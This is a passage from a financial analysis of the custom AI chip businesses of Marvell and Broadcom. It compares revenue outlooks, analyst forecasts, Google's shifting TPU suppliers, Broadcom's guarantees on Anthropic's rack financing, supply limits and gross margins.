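Custom chips probably account for some of the recent acceleration. In August Murphy told investors to expect the custom business to accelerate significantly from the second half of fiscal 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell CEO pins custom silicon acceleration to second half of fiscal 2027* (2026). But the data center total for the autumn quarter does not separate custom chips from optical and switching products, which were also growing quickly.

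Gross margin is an indirect indicator of custom chips' share of Marvell's sales, because custom chips usually have lower margins. Marvell's adjusted gross margin fell from 59.7% to 58.4% over the year to October 2026, which is consistent with custom chips becoming a larger part of sales. Marvell expects the margin to recover to between 59% and 60% in the January quarter, even as revenue grows by almost 25%. So either other products account for much of that growth or the newer custom chips are more profitable than the old ones.

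### How much of fiscal 2028 is custom

In March, May and August, Marvell described the custom part of its fiscal 2028 outlook as a growth rate. Custom revenue would at least double, and from May the company was saying "more than" double. The result depends on the fiscal 2027 base. On the March forecast the minimum was:

$1.5 billion × 1.2 × 2 = $3.6 billion

That was 24% of the $15 billion total Marvell expected at the time. The same amount would be only 16% of $22 billion, but the base has probably risen too. Data center revenue is on track to reach almost $10 billion in fiscal 2027. If custom chips are still a quarter of that, they will bring in about $2.5 billion in fiscal 2027 and at least $5 billion in fiscal 2028, or 23% of the total.

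The higher estimate fits the other numbers better. If Marvell's remaining businesses stay at around $2.3 billion a year, a $22 billion total implies nearly $20 billion of data center revenue, about twice the fiscal 2027 level. If custom revenue more than doubles, its share would then stay the same or rise slightly. Marvell would also pass its 2028 target of $18.8 billion about a year early, with roughly three-quarters of the revenue coming from products other than custom chips.

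To exceed $10 billion in fiscal 2029, revenue would have to double again from $5 billion, or nearly triple in a year from $3.6 billion. Marvell gave the $10 billion forecast two months before it signed the Google agreement, so it may not include all the revenue Marvell now expects from Google.

### Marvell's custom business beside Broadcom's

The companies' summer quarters ended a day apart in August 2026, so their sales are fairly comparable. Broadcom sold $12.2 billion of XPUs. If custom chips were a quarter of Marvell's data center revenue, they brought in about $540 million, and Broadcom's XPU sales were more than 20 times as large. Marvell's figure includes attach chips, so the gap in XPUs alone was wider.

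The companies' outlooks narrow this gap only slightly. Broadcom's outlook for fiscal 2027 implies about $84 billion of XPU revenue if its product mix stays the same as in its summer quarter. That is 17 times the $5 billion estimated for Marvell's fiscal 2028. For the following fiscal year, the same mix would give Broadcom about $168 billion, again about 17 times Marvell's $10 billion. Both Marvell figures are minimums, and Google's spending could raise them. Google would have to spend an average of $18.5 billion a year to earn its full warrant, but even that is only about a ninth of the XPU revenue that Broadcom's outlook implies for fiscal 2028.

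## Analysts' forecasts of custom chip growth and the doubts about them

Banks and research firms forecast custom chip sales using the companies' statements and information from parts suppliers and factories. Most expect rapid growth, but investors have been more skeptical. In early December 2026, Broadcom's shares were down 8% for the year and 36% below their peak, according to *摩根士丹利AI芯片首选换博通 估值仅10倍潜力巨大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

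### Forecasts in dollars and in chips

In December 2024, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would have $50 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027. His estimate left out Anthropic and OpenAI, and is now less than half of the company's outlook.

Other analysts forecast the number of chips. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley raised his forecast of Google's TPU purchases from about 3 million a year to 5 million in 2027 and 7 million in 2028, according to Aigazine's *Morgan Stanley sees Google TPU demand jumping to 7 million units*. Even the higher figures may be too low, since Fubon Research expects Google to have 12 million to 15 million TPUs in 2028, compared with 12.4 million data center GPUs from Nvidia, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. These counts are a weak guide to Broadcom's revenue, because Google also uses other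 suppliers and chips differ widely in price.

Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (April 2026) forecast that MediaTek would supply nearly 5 million custom AI server chips in 2028, or 26% of the total, second only to Broadcom. That implies about 19 million chips from all suppliers. If Fubon's forecast is also right, Google's TPUs would make up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them, leaving fairly little for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The two firms may count chips differently.

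JPMorgan forecast at the end of August 2026 that Broadcom's AI revenue would exceed $130 billion in fiscal 2027, according to 许 in *博通财报在即，摩根大通坚定看好*. Broadcom's outlook, which it raised days later, was $115 billion. In late October Morningstar still thought the outlook too low. It expected one financing deal for Anthropic to bring Broadcom nearly $60 billion in 2027, about half of its expected AI revenue.

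### Cancellation and Nvidia's yearly releases

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that companies often cancel their custom chip projects. Nvidia also releases a new generation of GPUs every year, so a finished custom chip has to beat GPUs that didn't exist when work on it began.

The largest programs have so far survived. Broadcom's XPU shipments in the summer quarter of 2026 were more than triple those of a year earlier, CRN reported, and both OpenAI's Jalapeño and Google's newest Broadcom-designed TPU, the 8i, went into production. Meta plans mass deployment of its most advanced accelerator, the MTIA 500, in late 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. But shipment totals don't include any designs that customers abandoned, so Huang may still be right about the average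 project.

Tan claims the new chips also compete on performance. He told investors in September that the TPU 8i at least matches Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, and that Jalapeño runs OpenAI's models at half the cost of a GPU. Tan has an interest in selling these chips, and the Jalapeño comparison uses the work that chip was designed for. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley is more reserved, although he made Broadcom his preferred chip stock on 30 November. He does not think custom chips are necessarily better than GPUs, but he expects Google's TPUs to at least hold their market share, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利将博通列为半导体行业首选股，取代英伟达，目标价505美元* (2026).

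Customers can also benefit from custom chips without installing any. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia equipment before deploying any TPUs, because it had a credible alternative. Such discounts help customers more than they help Broadcom or Marvell, since cheaper GPUs raise the break-even volume for a custom chip.

### Google's other suppliers

Google has long wanted to pay Broadcom less. Ma, Gardizy and Victor reported in *To Reduce AI Costs, Google Wants to Ditch Broadcom* that Google executives had discussed dropping Broadcom as early as 2027. The two companies could not agree on prices, according to The Decoder, and Google was considering developing its TPUs entirely in-house. Google instead signed the long-term agreement with Broadcom in April 2026, and gave MediaTek a version of the eighth-generation TPU called the 8t.

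MediaTek appeals to Google largely on cost. Broadcom sells Google a finished chip at a price that Counterpoint Research estimated includes a 15% to 20% markup, which Google hopes to avoid by dividing the work. MediaTek's own margin is also at risk. In May the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said Google was trying to buy wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, directly from TSMC, according to Wallstreetcn's *Will Google's New TPU Orders Flow to Intel?* (2026).

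Dividing the work has caused problems. JPMorgan found that Google's in-house team had trouble with the 8t. In *Google's chip revisions raise questions for MediaTek's growth plans*, Liu and Chen described reports that Google's engineering changes had delayed a TPU's tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Google seems undeterred, as Kuo said in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL stock dips premarket after breakout week* that it chose MediaTek as the only development partner for an upgraded ninth-generation TPU.

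Tan has answered that Broadcom is better at the job. In June he told analysts that its technology and execution were "vastly superior" to the alternatives, according to MarketBeat, and in September he said it had consistently brought TPUs to production fastest. JPMorgan gave a more specific account of the April agreement than Tan did. It said Google had committed to increase its TPU-related purchases from Broadcom every year for five years, and that Broadcom would be the main production partner for four generations. The bank believed that Google had brought in Marvell, Alchip and others to help its own engineers and to make attach chips. However, Google could still use a second production partner while keeping Broadcom as the main one.

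On 20 November Kuo reported that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of the TPU 8i by about 1 million chips, or about 20%, according to 东方财富网's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). That implies a cut from about 5 million to 4 million. Most of the chips removed from the plan were a more expensive version. Kuo expected Google to order more of MediaTek's 8t, though Google had not decided how many.

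The claim comes from one analyst's survey of the industry, and Tan's replies about Google all predate it. If it is right, the loss would be substantial but not ruinous. A million chips at $16,000 each, the lowest XPU price implied by Tan's 2024 projection, would be worth $16 billion, or 14% of Broadcom's outlook for fiscal 2027. Broadcom might replace some of that revenue. It said in September that demand exceeded its outlook, and Anthropic is due to receive 5 gigawatts of the same chip.

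Moore's model puts Google's weight at less than 40%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Morgan Stanley Dethrones Nvidia, Names Broadcom Its Top Chip Pick*. If that is a share of AI revenue in fiscal 2027, Google would bring in at most $46 billion, and losing a fifth of that would cost Broadcom about $9 billion, or 8% of the outlook.

The same doubt applies to Marvell's disputed Amazon and Microsoft programs. Marvell has less room for error than Broadcom, because its lead XPU program makes up a much larger share of its custom business than any one chip does of Broadcom's.

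### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI can pay

Large orders from Anthropic and OpenAI have made Broadcom less dependent on Google, but both customers rely on outside financing. On 9 June 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone launched the AI XPV Platform to help finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028. Apollo (2026) announced a first deal of $35 billion for Anthropic, covering a little over 1 gigawatt.

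Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's TPU deal is financed. A separate company, set up only for this deal, borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It repays the debt with the lease payments. Investors release their money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Broadcom therefore gets paid for its equipment long before Anthropic finishes paying for it.

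The $34.5 billion of debt includes $30 billion of senior debt, most of it at 5.75% interest, and $4.5 billion of junior debt at 8.5%. If the company runs short of money, it must repay the senior debt first.

Broadcom has given the senior lenders a residual value guarantee. Quartz (2026) reported that if Anthropic stops paying and a sale of the racks doesn't raise enough to repay these lenders, Broadcom must make up the difference. Junior lenders have no such protection. In its quarterly filing, Broadcom (2026) put its maximum exposure at $29 billion and said it could also take over the lease. The exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays.

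An invented example shows what Broadcom might owe. A leasing company borrows $10 billion to buy racks, $8 billion of it senior debt with a guarantee from the chip supplier. After two years, lease payments have reduced the senior debt to $5 billion. The customer then stops paying, and because newer chips have made the racks less valuable, they sell for only $2 billion:

$5 billion − $2 billion = $3 billion owed by the supplier

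The supplier would owe nothing if the racks sold for $5 billion or more, and the full $5 billion if nobody bought them. A fall in the racks' value would cost the supplier nothing as long as the customer kept paying.

Broadcom supported a second, larger deal for Anthropic on 26 October. The Reuters story *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, published by KSL, gave the size of the senior debt.

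| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt or financing | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt that Broadcom supports | $30 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Supported share of the total | 87% | 69% |
| Main financial firms | Apollo, Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley, Blackstone |

Investors took on more of the risk in the second deal, which suggests growing confidence in Anthropic. The conditions that would require Broadcom to pay are not public, according to *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026). If the support covers all the senior debt, the two deals could expose Broadcom to as much as $72.5 billion, more than the $66.7 billion of debt it had in May. Its exposure should peak below that, since Anthropic will be paying off the first deal while the second builds up.

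More guarantees may follow. At the first deal's price of up to $35 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy about 2 of the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic plans to add in 2027, but it would cover all five at the $11.5 billion of revenue per gigawatt implied by Broadcom's outlooks. The credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase its risk; the second deal came less than five months after the first.

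Broadcom argues that taking the risk makes very large sales possible. In Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Tan argued that the October deal proved investors were willing to finance the growth in AI computing. The guarantee also makes borrowing cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that it lowered the interest rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, saving up to $660 million a year on the $24 billion of debt paying 5.75%.

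Anthropic's revenue growth also supports that case. Its annualized revenue was more than $47 billion by May 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic also disclosed $161 billion of noncancelable orders with Broadcom, although Broadcom will receive that money only if Anthropic is able to pay.

Morningstar considers the risk low because Broadcom would lose money only if Anthropic defaulted and demand for AI collapsed so far that lenders could not find another use for the chips. But a collapse in demand is one of the most likely reasons for Anthropic to default, and it would also reduce Broadcom's sales to other customers. Broadcom would still owe its suppliers. In May it had $128 billion of purchase commitments that it could not cancel, nearly all for fiscal 2027 and 2028.

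### Data centers, memory and substrates

Customers that can afford the chips may still lack somewhere to install them. In September analysts asked Tan why Broadcom's outlook was so far below its customers' plans. "We can ship significantly more," he replied, according to CRN, but he was not sure that customers could install the chips in time. Unfinished buildings or a shortage of memory could delay them. Tan was probably referring to the memory that customers buy for their servers, since the fast memory inside an XPU comes with the chip. If Broadcom shipped too early, customers would also have a stockpile to use up before they ordered more.

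Tan also said he would raise the outlook if Broadcom could secure more supply, so its own production must also be a limit. Besides the Singapore factory for substrates, Broadcom is expanding its production of lasers for optical links. It expected to spend $1.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the autumn quarter, up from $532 million in the summer.

Broadcom plans to deliver 6 gigawatts to Anthropic by the end of 2027. By August 2026, lenders had provided about $15.2 billion for five data center sites that will hold 1.43 gigawatts of Anthropic's equipment. The rest could go into other companies' data centers, including Google's, but someone has to build those and find the electricity.

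Moore believes land and power will eventually limit the industry more than chip supply does. 中财网 reported on 5 December that Tan expects shortages of AI chips, power and memory to last 18 months. If that period is counted from the report date, the shortages would last until about June 2028, more than halfway through the fiscal year in which Broadcom expects $230 billion of AI revenue.

### What Broadcom earns on each dollar of XPU sales

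As of early May 2026, the growth in AI sales had not reduced Broadcom's chip margins. Semiconductor revenue was $15.0 billion in the quarter to 3 May, up 79% from a year earlier. Over the same period, gross margin on those sales rose from 68.7% to 69.5%, and operating margin rose from 57% to 62%.

Margins have since come under pressure as XPUs have become a larger share of sales. For the whole company, including its software business, adjusted operating income was 68% of revenue in the summer quarter, and Broadcom expected 66% in the autumn. Revenue was due to rise by $5.2 billion between the two quarters, almost all from AI, and operating income by about $2.9 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue would therefore add about 55 cents of operating income, compared with an average of 68 cents in the summer.

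Memory is one reason for this. Suppose a supplier earns $7,000 of gross profit on a $10,000 chip, then adds $5,000 worth of memory, on which it earns only $750. Its gross profit per chip rises to $7,750, but its gross margin falls from 70% to 52%.

In September Tan repeated his 2024 argument that operating margin matters more than gross margin. Revenue has grown much faster than operating spending, but the remaining savings are small. Research, sales and administration took up only 7.7% of semiconductor revenue in the spring quarter, so even eliminating them would offset a gross margin decline of at most 7.7 percentage points.

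Broadcom's purchase commitments suggest that gross margin could fall further. In May, these commitments came to $55 billion for fiscal 2027. Semiconductor revenue that year should be about $132 billion if AI revenue is $115 billion and other chips keep selling at their autumn rate. If all $55 billion of purchases went into chips sold that year, semiconductor gross margin could be no higher than about 58%. Some of the purchases will probably go into chips for fiscal 2028, so the margin may be higher. Even at 58%, gross profit on chips would be about $77 billion, nearly twice the spring quarter's annualized rate.
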